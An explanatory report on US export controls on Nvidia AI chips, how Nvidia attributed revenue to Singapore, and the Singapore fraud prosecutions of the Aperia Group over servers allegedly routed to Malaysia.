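# Singapore and Malaysia as re-export hubs for Nvidia hardware: the revenue figures, the distributors and the flow of computing power to Chinese firms

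## How Nvidia hardware is sold and what US law restricts

Nvidia, an American company based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the processors used to train and run AI models. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful GPUs to China, but Chinese companies have continued to get access to them, partly through Singapore and Malaysia. Firms in those two countries buy servers built around Nvidia's chips. Some run the servers in data centres and rent the computing power to customers abroad, while others resell the servers.

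A country re-exports goods when it imports them from one country and sends them on to another. This is an ordinary part of trade, and Singapore, a port city with little industry of its own in this field, relies heavily on it. For several years Nvidia's accounts attributed up to about a fifth of its revenue to Singapore, although very little of the hardware went there. Re-export becomes diversion when controlled hardware reaches a user or country other than the one the buyer declared or the law allows. Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have brought charges over some of these sales.

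### One server, from the factory to the user

A common unit in this trade is a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes its data-centre chips in Taiwan. The stacks of fast memory beside each GPU come mostly from South Korea. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its quarterly report of 26 August that its business depends on a reliable supply from partners overseas, especially in Taiwan and South Korea.

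Eight finished GPUs go onto one circuit board, and the board goes to a server maker, which adds ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies, cooling and a case. Some server makers sell under their own brand, and others build to a large client's design. Both kinds usually buy the GPUs from Nvidia, which makes them direct customers. Distributors, cloud companies and AI developers can also be direct customers. Anyone who gets the hardware through one of these firms is an indirect customer.

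Suppose a cloud company in Indonesia wants ten such servers. It orders them from a distributor in Singapore. The distributor buys them from a server maker in Taiwan, which sends the invoice to Singapore. The cloud company has rented data centre space in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, so the servers travel from Taiwan to Johor without entering Singapore. The cloud company then rents them over the network to an animation studio in Japan.

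Nothing in this invented example is irregular. But if a Chinese AI company took the place of the Japanese studio, every document up to the delivery of the hardware to the data centre could stay the same.

Nvidia's own accounts would show none of the last four countries, because it now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its head office, in this case Taiwan. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, it recorded $27.0 billion under Taiwan, 28% of its total revenue of $96.2 billion. Nvidia noted that the end customer and the place of delivery may be elsewhere, and that it has no physical control of its products after the sale and must rely on the compliance programmes of its customers and partners. In practice, a seller asks the buyer to name the end user and then has to judge whether the answer is true.

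### Which chips the rules cover, and where

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These require licences for trade in advanced chips rather than banning it outright. Each licence permits a particular transaction, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

The regulations sort goods into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips fall mainly into class 3A090, and computers and boards that contain them into class 4A090, so the controls cover the eight-GPU server as well as loose chips. A chip's classification depends chiefly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold since October 2023 has been 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second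 on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. Other measures also matter, including performance density (computing power relative to chip area) and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data).

Nvidia's A100 belongs to the Ampere generation. The H100, the H200 and the slower H20 belong to the next generation, Hopper, and the B200 and GB200 are Blackwell chips. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the second half of 2026. All of these are data-centre products, but the US controls also cover some of the most powerful gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090.

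US export regulations can cover a machine shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia on two grounds. US-origin goods remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirmed that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing goods.

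The licence requirement therefore still applies after the first sale. It covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. If the distributor in Singapore sends its servers to Shanghai, it is re-exporting them and needs a US licence, even though it is not an American firm. A data centre in Johor that hands its servers to a new owner in Malaysia is making an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence, depending on who the new owner is and what it will do with them.

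### Knowledge, and the head office of the buyer

Some licence requirements depend only on the destination, so a controlled chip for China needs a licence whatever the buyer wants it for. Others apply when the seller has "knowledge" that the product will be put to a forbidden use.

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the regulations than in everyday speech. It includes certainty and awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. A distributor cannot protect itself by asking no questions when a company founded last month, with no data centre, places an order for delivery to a freight forwarder. But the test applies to the time of the transaction, so a seller who made honest enquiries and got convincing false answers did not have knowledge merely because the servers later turned up in China. That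 seller may still face penalties. Nvidia warned its investors that it could be penalised for a violation of export law that occurred without its knowledge.

Since November 2023, the US has also required a licence for controlled chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule applies wherever the chips are delivered. Without this rule, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, have it order the chips that the parent may not import, and run them in Malaysia for the parent.

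There was some doubt in 2025 and early 2026 about whether this 2023 requirement still stood, because a later rule had rewritten the relevant text and the government had then dropped that rule. BIS settled the point on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the requirement had remained in force for subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to the question of whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

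The requirement depends on where a company's head office and ultimate parent are, so it does not cover an independent Singaporean company merely because that company has Chinese customers.

Until November 2026, the regulations also did not cover the renting of computing power. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014. On that reading, nothing was exported when a customer in another country used chips over a network, because the chips stayed where they were. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that US export controls had therefore not barred a data centre from giving this remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not go without a licence.

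### The main rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, for China. The government had already told Nvidia in August that the A100 and H100 needed licences for China and Russia.
- October 2023: BIS widened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They now also covered the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and they extended to further countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The head-office requirement dates from this revision.
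- December 2024: another BIS rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), changed the controls on chipmaking equipment, supercomputers and some advanced computing goods.
- 15 January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
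- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that the H20, which the company had been selling to China without a licence, now needed one. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS eased its treatment of licence applications for certain chips to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
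- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect, which also introduced a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for almost two years from January 2025. It would have required a licence for Nvidia's data-centre chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Most countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would have been in the middle tier, with access to the chips under a complicated set of licensing conditions. Industry and several US allies protested. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed it, states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Its licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia therefore had no effect on trade.

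### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

Nvidia can ship products below the control thresholds, such as many gaming and workstation GPUs, without a licence. It can ship the H20 and the H200 only to customers for whom the US government has granted a licence. The January 2026 policy did not extend this licensing option to Blackwell chips, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) still described Grace Blackwell chips as export-banned in mid-November.

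Under the policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), an exporter seeking a licence to sell the H200 to China must certify that the United States has enough supply of the chip, that making it for China will not take factory capacity from American users, and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. A processor made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer therefore passes through the United States, where it incurs a 25% import tariff. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of this tariff on to customers.

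Sales also needed China's permission as well as Washington's, because the Chinese government restricted purchases to favour domestic chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences granted case by case. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

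Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast included no further sales of them. A Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. As of early December 2026, Nvidia may sell the H200 to licensed Chinese customers but has stopped doing so, and it still cannot sell its newer data-centre chips to China.

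### The difference between China and its neighbours

Before 19 November 2026, a seller could ship the same hardware to Singapore or Malaysia without a US licence if the buyer was not on a US restricted list and had no head office or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, and if the seller knew of no forbidden use or onward shipment. A server maker could fill such an order for H100 or Blackwell servers as it would fill one from Germany. The same order from Shanghai required a licence, which BIS would refuse in most cases. From late 2023, the same applied to an order from a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Johor. Neighbouring Vietnam came under the licence requirement in 2023, so location in South-East Asia did not by itself explain the freer treatment of Singapore and Malaysia.

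That difference makes the two countries useful to a middleman. A distributor in Singapore could buy Blackwell servers without a licence by naming itself, or a data centre in Malaysia, as the end user. The sale was lawful if the named end user was the real one. If the servers instead went on to China, that second shipment required a licence, but the server maker in Taiwan might have seen only the paperwork for the first.

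## What the Singapore figure in Nvidia's accounts measured

Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia's reports to investors broke down its revenue by billing location, the country to which it addressed the customer's invoice. The reports listed the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and China separately and grouped all other countries together. In fiscal 2025, which ended in late January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, more than to Taiwan or China.

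The annual figures below come from Nvidia's report for fiscal 2025, and the quarterly figures come from its reports for the quarters to April and July 2025. The figures for the second half of fiscal 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| Period | Billed to Singapore ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (to 29 January 2023) | 2,288 | 26,974 | 8.5% |
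| Fiscal 2024 (to 28 January 2024) | 6,831 | 60,922 | 11.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 (to 26 January 2025) | 23,684 | 130,497 | 18.1% |
| Quarter to 28 April 2024 | 4,037 | 26,044 | 15.5% |
| Quarter to 28 July 2024 | 5,622 | 30,040 | 18.7% |
| Half-year to 26 January 2025 | 14,025 | 74,413 | 18.8% |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | 9,017 | 44,062 | 20.5% |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | 10,156 | 46,743 | 21.7% |

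Nvidia rounded the last of these shares to 22%. That figure is the most recent one for Singapore the company has published, as the Straits Times explainer *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026) pointed out.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue fluctuated. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore fell by 18% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Chen in *Nvidia's global chessboard*. If that fall is measured from the previous quarter, the half-year's $14.0 billion splits into about $7.7 billion in the third quarter (22% of Nvidia's revenue) and $6.3 billion in the fourth (16%). The much-discussed 22% share in the July 2025 quarter would then have been about the same as the share nine months earlier.

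### Why the invoices went to Singapore

Nvidia explained in a footnote to the Singapore line that customers used the country "to centralize invoicing" and that its products almost always went elsewhere. It did not say why customers chose Singapore, but large companies often organise their purchasing this way.

An American cloud company with data centres in Japan, India, Australia and Malaysia can let each local subsidiary order its own hardware, or it can set up one company in Singapore to buy for all of them. The Singapore company negotiates a single price, receives a single invoice and pays it from one dollar account. It then charges each subsidiary for the equipment it receives. The group has fewer bank accounts and currencies to manage, and any profit on these internal sales is made in Singapore, where corporate tax is low.

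A server maker can do the same, using an office in Singapore to buy GPUs for factories in other countries. In both cases Nvidia would have recorded the sale under Singapore, although the hardware never went there.

In *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, Zuhair named tax, logistics and regulation as the usual reasons for central invoicing, but noted that Nvidia had not given its own. Zuhair also pointed out that the Singapore figure included more than AI hardware. Nvidia's table covered everything it sold, including chips for gaming cards. Several makers of these cards, including Zotac and Inno3D, have operations in Singapore.

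### How much hardware arrived there

Nvidia reported in a footnote for fiscal 2025 that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue, or less than $2.6 billion out of $130.5 billion. Even if all of those shipments were also invoiced to Singapore, more than $21 billion of the $23.7 billion invoiced there must have been for products delivered elsewhere.

In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, said that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Tan said the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country, and that global companies commonly centralise billing in a regional hub.

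Both figures are upper limits, so both can be correct, as they would be if the true share were 0.8%. They may also refer to different periods, since TrendForce reported Tan's statement on 19 February, a week before Nvidia published its accounts for fiscal 2025. Nvidia and the minister may also have counted different things. A server board that stays in Singapore for a week before being re-exported is a shipment to Singapore, but a government that counts hardware for use in the country might leave it out. Neither Nvidia nor the minister explained their method in enough detail to settle this.

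One per cent of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue is $1.3 billion, so the minister's statement was consistent with substantial deliveries to Singapore, some of which could have been re-exported.

Both figures also leave out much of the trade in finished servers, because Nvidia's shipment usually ends at the server maker's factory. If a factory in Taiwan puts eight GPUs into a server and sends it to a distributor in Singapore, Nvidia has shipped only to Taiwan. The 2% in its accounts therefore measures what Nvidia itself sent to Singapore, and more of its hardware could have arrived there inside other companies' products.

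### The nationality of the customers

In its report for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia added a statement that over 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from customers based in the United States. It repeated the statement in its next report, for both the July quarter and the half-year.

"Controlled" here means products in the two main US control classes, which Nvidia listed as including the A100, H100, H200, B200 and GB200. Nvidia did not publish the Singapore revenue from these products alone, but it cannot have been more than the whole Singapore line, which was $19.2 billion for the half-year. Orders for controlled products from customers outside the United States therefore came to less than about $190 million in those six months.

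This is strong evidence that American companies' purchasing accounted for most of the AI hardware on the Singapore line in those two quarters. It does not follow, as Zuhair concluded, that there was no possibility of AI chips going from Singapore to China, because Nvidia's footnote covers only the customers who placed orders with Nvidia. If an American server maker ordered GPUs through a Singapore office, built servers with them and sold the servers to a distributor in Singapore, the order still came from a customer based in the United States. The footnote gives no information about the distributor or its buyers.

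The statement covers only the first two quarters of fiscal 2026, so it does not apply to the $23.7 billion of fiscal 2025. It also does not cover products outside the two control classes, such as most gaming cards and network equipment. The slower H20 was not on its list.

### The change of method in November 2025

On 19 November 2025 Nvidia filed its report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 October. In it Nvidia began to sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing location. The new table had lines for the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other". Singapore no longer had its own line, and revenue from any direct customer headquartered there went into "Other".

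Nvidia explained in a footnote that billing location often reflected where a customer centralised its invoices, although the products almost always went elsewhere. The company believed that customers' headquarters gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, and it recalculated the earlier periods in the table on the new basis.

The new method can also obscure where hardware ends up, because it counts sales to Taiwanese server makers under Taiwan wherever the servers go. Nvidia therefore added an estimate that, in the October quarter, 86% of its data-centre revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for the whole of fiscal 2026 was 76%.

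That leaves 24% for the rest of the world. Revenue from Taiwanese companies was $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so up to about $10 billion of it came from data-centre hardware for end customers outside the United States and Europe. This amount would include purchases by cloud companies in Singapore and Malaysia from Taiwanese server makers, and purchases by customers in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and elsewhere. Nvidia has not broken it down further.

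### One quarter under both methods

Nvidia recalculated its earlier figures, so the two methods can be compared for the same sales. The headquarters figures here come from the comparison column in Nvidia's August 2026 report. All amounts are for the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025.

| Country | By billing location ($ million) | By headquarters ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
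| United States | 23,470 | 32,897 | +9,427 |
| Taiwan | 8,529 | 8,902 | +373 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2,769 | 3,985 | +1,216 |
| Singapore | 10,156 | No separate line | |
| Other | 1,819 | 959 | |
| Singapore and Other together | 11,975 | 959 | −11,016 |
| Total | 46,743 | 46,743 | 0 |

Singapore accounted for $10.2 billion by billing location. By customer headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for $959 million. This "Other" group includes Europe, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia as well as Singapore, so direct customers headquartered in Singapore bought at most $959 million of products from Nvidia in the quarter.

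At least $9.2 billion of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore, or about 90%, therefore came from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. The table does not show how much came from each. But the change of method added $9.4 billion to the US figure, far more than it added to the figures for Taiwan and China combined, which fits Nvidia's statement that American customers placed nearly all the orders for controlled chips.

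The comparison cannot show where the hardware ended up, because both methods classify only Nvidia's direct customer. In the invented example of the Indonesian cloud company that bought ten servers through a distributor in Singapore and installed them in Johor, that customer was the server maker in Taiwan. If the server maker had its Nvidia invoices sent to Taiwan, both methods would have put the sale under Taiwan. If it had them sent to a purchasing office in Singapore, the sale would have appeared under Singapore until 2025. The distributor's address would have made no difference in either case.

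Nvidia's accounts have never listed Malaysia separately. In the July 2025 quarter, Nvidia billed at most $1.8 billion to Malaysian addresses, the total for the "Other" billing locations that included Malaysia. Malaysian data centres could have received Nvidia hardware worth more than that, because server makers in other countries can also supply them.

### Chinese companies with invoices outside China

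The change of method also raised the figure for China. For fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to addresses in China and Hong Kong, but it attributed $25.0 billion to companies with headquarters there. Nvidia must therefore have billed Chinese companies for at least $7.9 billion at addresses in other countries.

Nvidia has not said which countries these were or what the companies bought. The gap between the two China figures was $4.1 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $1.2 billion in the next quarter. On 9 April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the April quarter, before the requirement took effect, and none to customers based in China in the July quarter. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies had been buying H20s through purchasing offices abroad, which was legal at the time.

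Some of those offices may have been in Singapore. In the April 2025 quarter, the "Other" line by billing location was $1.6 billion, so at least $2.5 billion of the $4.1 billion must have been recorded under Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. This would fit Nvidia's statement about American customers, since the H20 was not on its list of controlled products.

These purchases are not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia knew that the buyers were Chinese, since it later classified them as such, and a Chinese company that sells computers worldwide may have ordinary reasons to buy components abroad. But the purchases complicate the claim that only American companies used central invoicing in Singapore. Nvidia's published figures support that claim for controlled chips in the first half of fiscal 2026. They do not show how much of the Singapore revenue came from Chinese customers for other products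 or in earlier years.

### The accounts of Nvidia's own company in Singapore

A much larger figure began to circulate in November 2026, after the Financial Times examined the accounts of Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd. The subsidiary recorded revenue of US$117.8 billion for the 12 months to January 2026. Sales to another Nvidia company accounted for $13.6 billion of this, leaving about $104 billion from outside customers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). *Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd* (2026), from the business database EMIS, lists the subsidiary as a wholesaler of electronic parts, established in May 2000, with an estimated staff of more than 50.

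The $104 billion in that headline is revenue from sales made by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary. The Singapore line in Nvidia's revenue table counted sales to customers with Singapore addresses, so the headline is wrong to present the $104 billion as a continuation of it. If Nvidia Singapore sells GPUs to a server maker and sends the invoice to Taipei, the sale is part of the subsidiary's revenue, but it would have appeared under Taiwan in the old table.

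In fiscal 2025, the Singapore line in Nvidia's table was $23.7 billion. The subsidiary's outside revenue that year must have been about $61 billion, because the Financial Times reported that it grew by 72% the following year. At least $37 billion of the subsidiary's sales in fiscal 2025 therefore went to customers with billing addresses outside Singapore.

The $104 billion cannot be a measure of sales to Asia either. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia's revenue from all customers headquartered outside the United States, including those in Taiwan and China, was $66.3 billion. Allowing for small differences between the two sets of accounts, Nvidia Singapore must therefore have sold at least $38 billion of products to American companies. This matches the Financial Times' description of the subsidiary as a global hub with customers worldwide. The newspaper added that only a small quantity of Nvidia's chips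 ends up in or passes through Singapore.

The subsidiary made a profit of $53 million for the year, less than 0.05% of its revenue. The Financial Times took this as a sign that Nvidia had little scope to benefit from Singapore's low corporate tax. One would expect a margin this thin from a company that buys products from the rest of its group and resells them at nearly the same price.

### Why Nvidia dropped the Singapore line

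The subsidiary's accounts attracted attention because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it helped move Nvidia chips to China, and it denies wrongdoing. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal, and stopped reporting revenue from Singapore at around the same time. Nvidia did not respond when Rogelberg asked whether the two were connected.

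Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation and that public information alone could not settle the question. Two facts weaken the suspicion a little, though neither rules out a connection. After Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June, it published one more report with a Singapore line, in late August, which contained the highest quarterly figure in the table above, and it dropped the line only in November. The new method also added $7.9 billion to the published figure for China in fiscal 2025, so it was a poor way to draw attention away from Nvidia's Chinese customers.

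Some of the criticism in November 2026 was wrong. The journalist and investor Nicole Perlroth wrote on 18 November that Nvidia had given no reason for the change, but the company had explained it in a footnote a year earlier. The commentator Kevin Bass quoted that footnote in a separate post on 20 November. News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?* (2026) compared both claims with the filing and found that Bass was right, but agreed with Perlroth that investors had lost information. Nobody outside the company has been able to track the amount billed to Singapore since the quarter to July 2025.

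Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive three weeks earlier, spoke about the change at a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives these filings, objected that the new table does not show where the chips went, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing*. Stark is right, but the old table did not show this either. Nvidia warned under both tables that the end customer and the shipping location might be in a different country. The footnote on shipments contained the most useful information about deliveries to Singapore, and Nvidia removed it along with the Singapore line.

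### Whether the share was a sign of smuggling

In 2025 some US lawmakers and commentators took the size of Singapore's share alone as a sign that chips were reaching China. Tan's statement in February of that year responded to this concern. The argument is plausible at first, because Singapore is small and could not use $24 billion of Nvidia's products in a year, and its share of the company's revenue more than doubled in the two years after the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022.

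Nvidia's figures for shipments and headquarters show that most of the products never went to Singapore, contrary to the assumption in the first part of the argument that they went there and then had to go somewhere else.

The growth in data-centre spending may also explain why Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose. From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, revenue billed to Singapore grew about tenfold. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from data-centre processors and systems grew ninefold, from $11.3 billion to $102.2 billion, while its gaming revenue rose by only a quarter. If the companies that had their invoices sent to Singapore were mainly buying for data centres, their share would have risen sharply without any smuggling.

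This explanation works less well for the first half of fiscal 2026, when revenue billed to Singapore doubled from a year earlier while worldwide revenue from data-centre processors and systems rose by 62%. But Nvidia attributed over 99% of the controlled products in that period to American customers, so an increase in their orders could account for the difference.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is equally weak evidence that smuggling did not happen. A diversion scheme in which a distributor bought from a server maker could have grown for years without increasing the revenue Nvidia reported for Singapore.

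Even a scheme that bought from Nvidia directly and had its invoices sent to Singapore would have been hard to notice in the Singapore figure. Buying $300 million of servers in the quarter to July 2025, for example, would have raised Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue by about half a percentage point, whereas the share had fallen by roughly six points in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Estimates of how many chips were diverted to China therefore have to rely on other evidence.

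## The Aperia case: servers bought in Singapore and sent to Malaysia

Singapore's prosecution of the Aperia Group concerns finished servers that the group's companies bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Nvidia's revenue figures could not reveal these purchases because the companies were indirect customers. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the group's officers falsely told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. The Singapore government traced servers in the case as far as Malaysia but has not announced where they ended up.

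By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The group's former chief executive has pleaded not guilty, and the Aperia companies deny wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the charges yet.

### The tip and the first arrests

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, told reporters that the tip had not come from the United States or any other government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

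On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The police were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Megaspeed, the cloud company that Nvidia later blocked, came under investigation the same month.

Prosecutors charged three men the next day. They charged two Singaporeans from Aperia International, chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun and head of sales Aaron Woon Guo Jie, with conspiring to defraud a server supplier. They charged Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, with defrauding a supplier. According to the police, Li controlled a separate Singapore company called Luxuriate Your Life.

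These first charges referred to the goods only as "items", and the police did not mention Nvidia, as The Sun Malaysia noted. Local media had already reported a connection with Nvidia's chips.

### What the minister disclosed

At a press conference on 3 March 2025, Shanmugam used a map to show the servers' route. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said the authorities "assessed" that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and items under US export control, but they did not know for certain. He could not say how many servers there were.

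He also did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He said Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders, so it had asked the United States about the suppliers and Malaysia about where the servers went.

When a reporter asked who had been deceived, Shanmugam said that customs-related declarations to Singapore's agencies about the servers' ultimate destination might have been inaccurate, in which case those agencies would have been defrauded. The fraud charges instead allege false statements to the suppliers. Shanmugam had warned that the charges might change as information came in, and Singapore Customs was separately looking into offences under the customs and trade laws. But when the police described the charges in detail in July 2026, none was for a false customs declaration.

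### The value of the transactions

On 6 March 2025, prosecutors brought a second fraud charge against Wei and Woon, this time over Super Micro, and a new charge against Li under the Computer Misuse Act (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). The police later said Li's charge was for helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account.

A week later prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). This figure dates from March 2025, before prosecutors brought charges over Asus servers.

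The court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). In June 2025 prosecutors asked for another eight weeks. They told the court that the police were following leads but were not ready for a pre-trial conference (Malay Mail, 2025).

On 2 April 2026, more than a year after the raids, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identified the alleged victim as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. The court set Lim's bail at S$350,000, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026).

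### The charges of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the police announced the first charges against companies in the case. Three of the four made up what the police called the Aperia Group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The fourth was Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors charged Woon, Lim and Li with further offences that day, and brought the new charges against Wei and the Aperia companies on 6 July.

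The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the main allegation, that Wei, Woon and Lim conspired to falsely tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the three Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. Each of the three officers faces eight fraud charges. According to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), the companies also face eight in total: five for Aperia International, two for Aperia Cloud Services (II) and one for A-Speed Infotech. Prosecutors therefore appear to have identified eight occasions or sets of statements, and to attribute each to one company and all three officers.

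Prosecutors allege that Li lied to Super Micro twice in November 2023 by saying that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to other companies. He also allegedly presented himself as an employee of the company, which police say he controlled. A business that leases out its own servers could be an ordinary Super Micro customer, so the alleged lie would have made the order look routine. Li is also charged with fraudulent trading, which means knowingly taking part in running a business for a fraudulent purpose, and with helping a director of another company to neglect his duties.

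The police also traced money to the Aperia officers. They allege that Wei bought a Good Class Bungalow, the most exclusive category of private house in Singapore, for about S$55 million between July and October 2024, and that about S$38 million of this came from crime. Wei allegedly received another S$5.8 million in his bank accounts, including S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds. Woon and Lim each allegedly received about S$1.2 million, including about S$1 million in criminal proceeds.

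The police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and issued an order that prevents the sale or transfer of the house. News reports gave the value of the seized assets as S$56 million, but the house was not seized, and its full value is higher than the share that prosecutors attribute to crime.

### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to police figures reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi was then a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025 and that Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global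 Financial 35, one for each transaction.

These are money-laundering charges. Prosecutors allege that Aperia International obtained the servers by deceiving its suppliers, which made the servers the benefits of a crime, and that Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired them with reasonable grounds to believe this. Shi faces all 41 charges because he allegedly consented to the purchases as an officer of the two companies. The case against all three therefore depends on the alleged fraud by Aperia International, since without it the servers would not be the benefits of a crime.

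The November charges also help explain why prosecutors regard Aperia's statements as false. A company that sells its servers is not their end user. If Aperia International named itself as the end user of these 917 machines and then sold them to two other Singapore companies, the sales are evidence against it even if the machines never left Singapore. It could still argue that it meant to keep them when it ordered them, but 41 sales in ten months would make this harder to believe.

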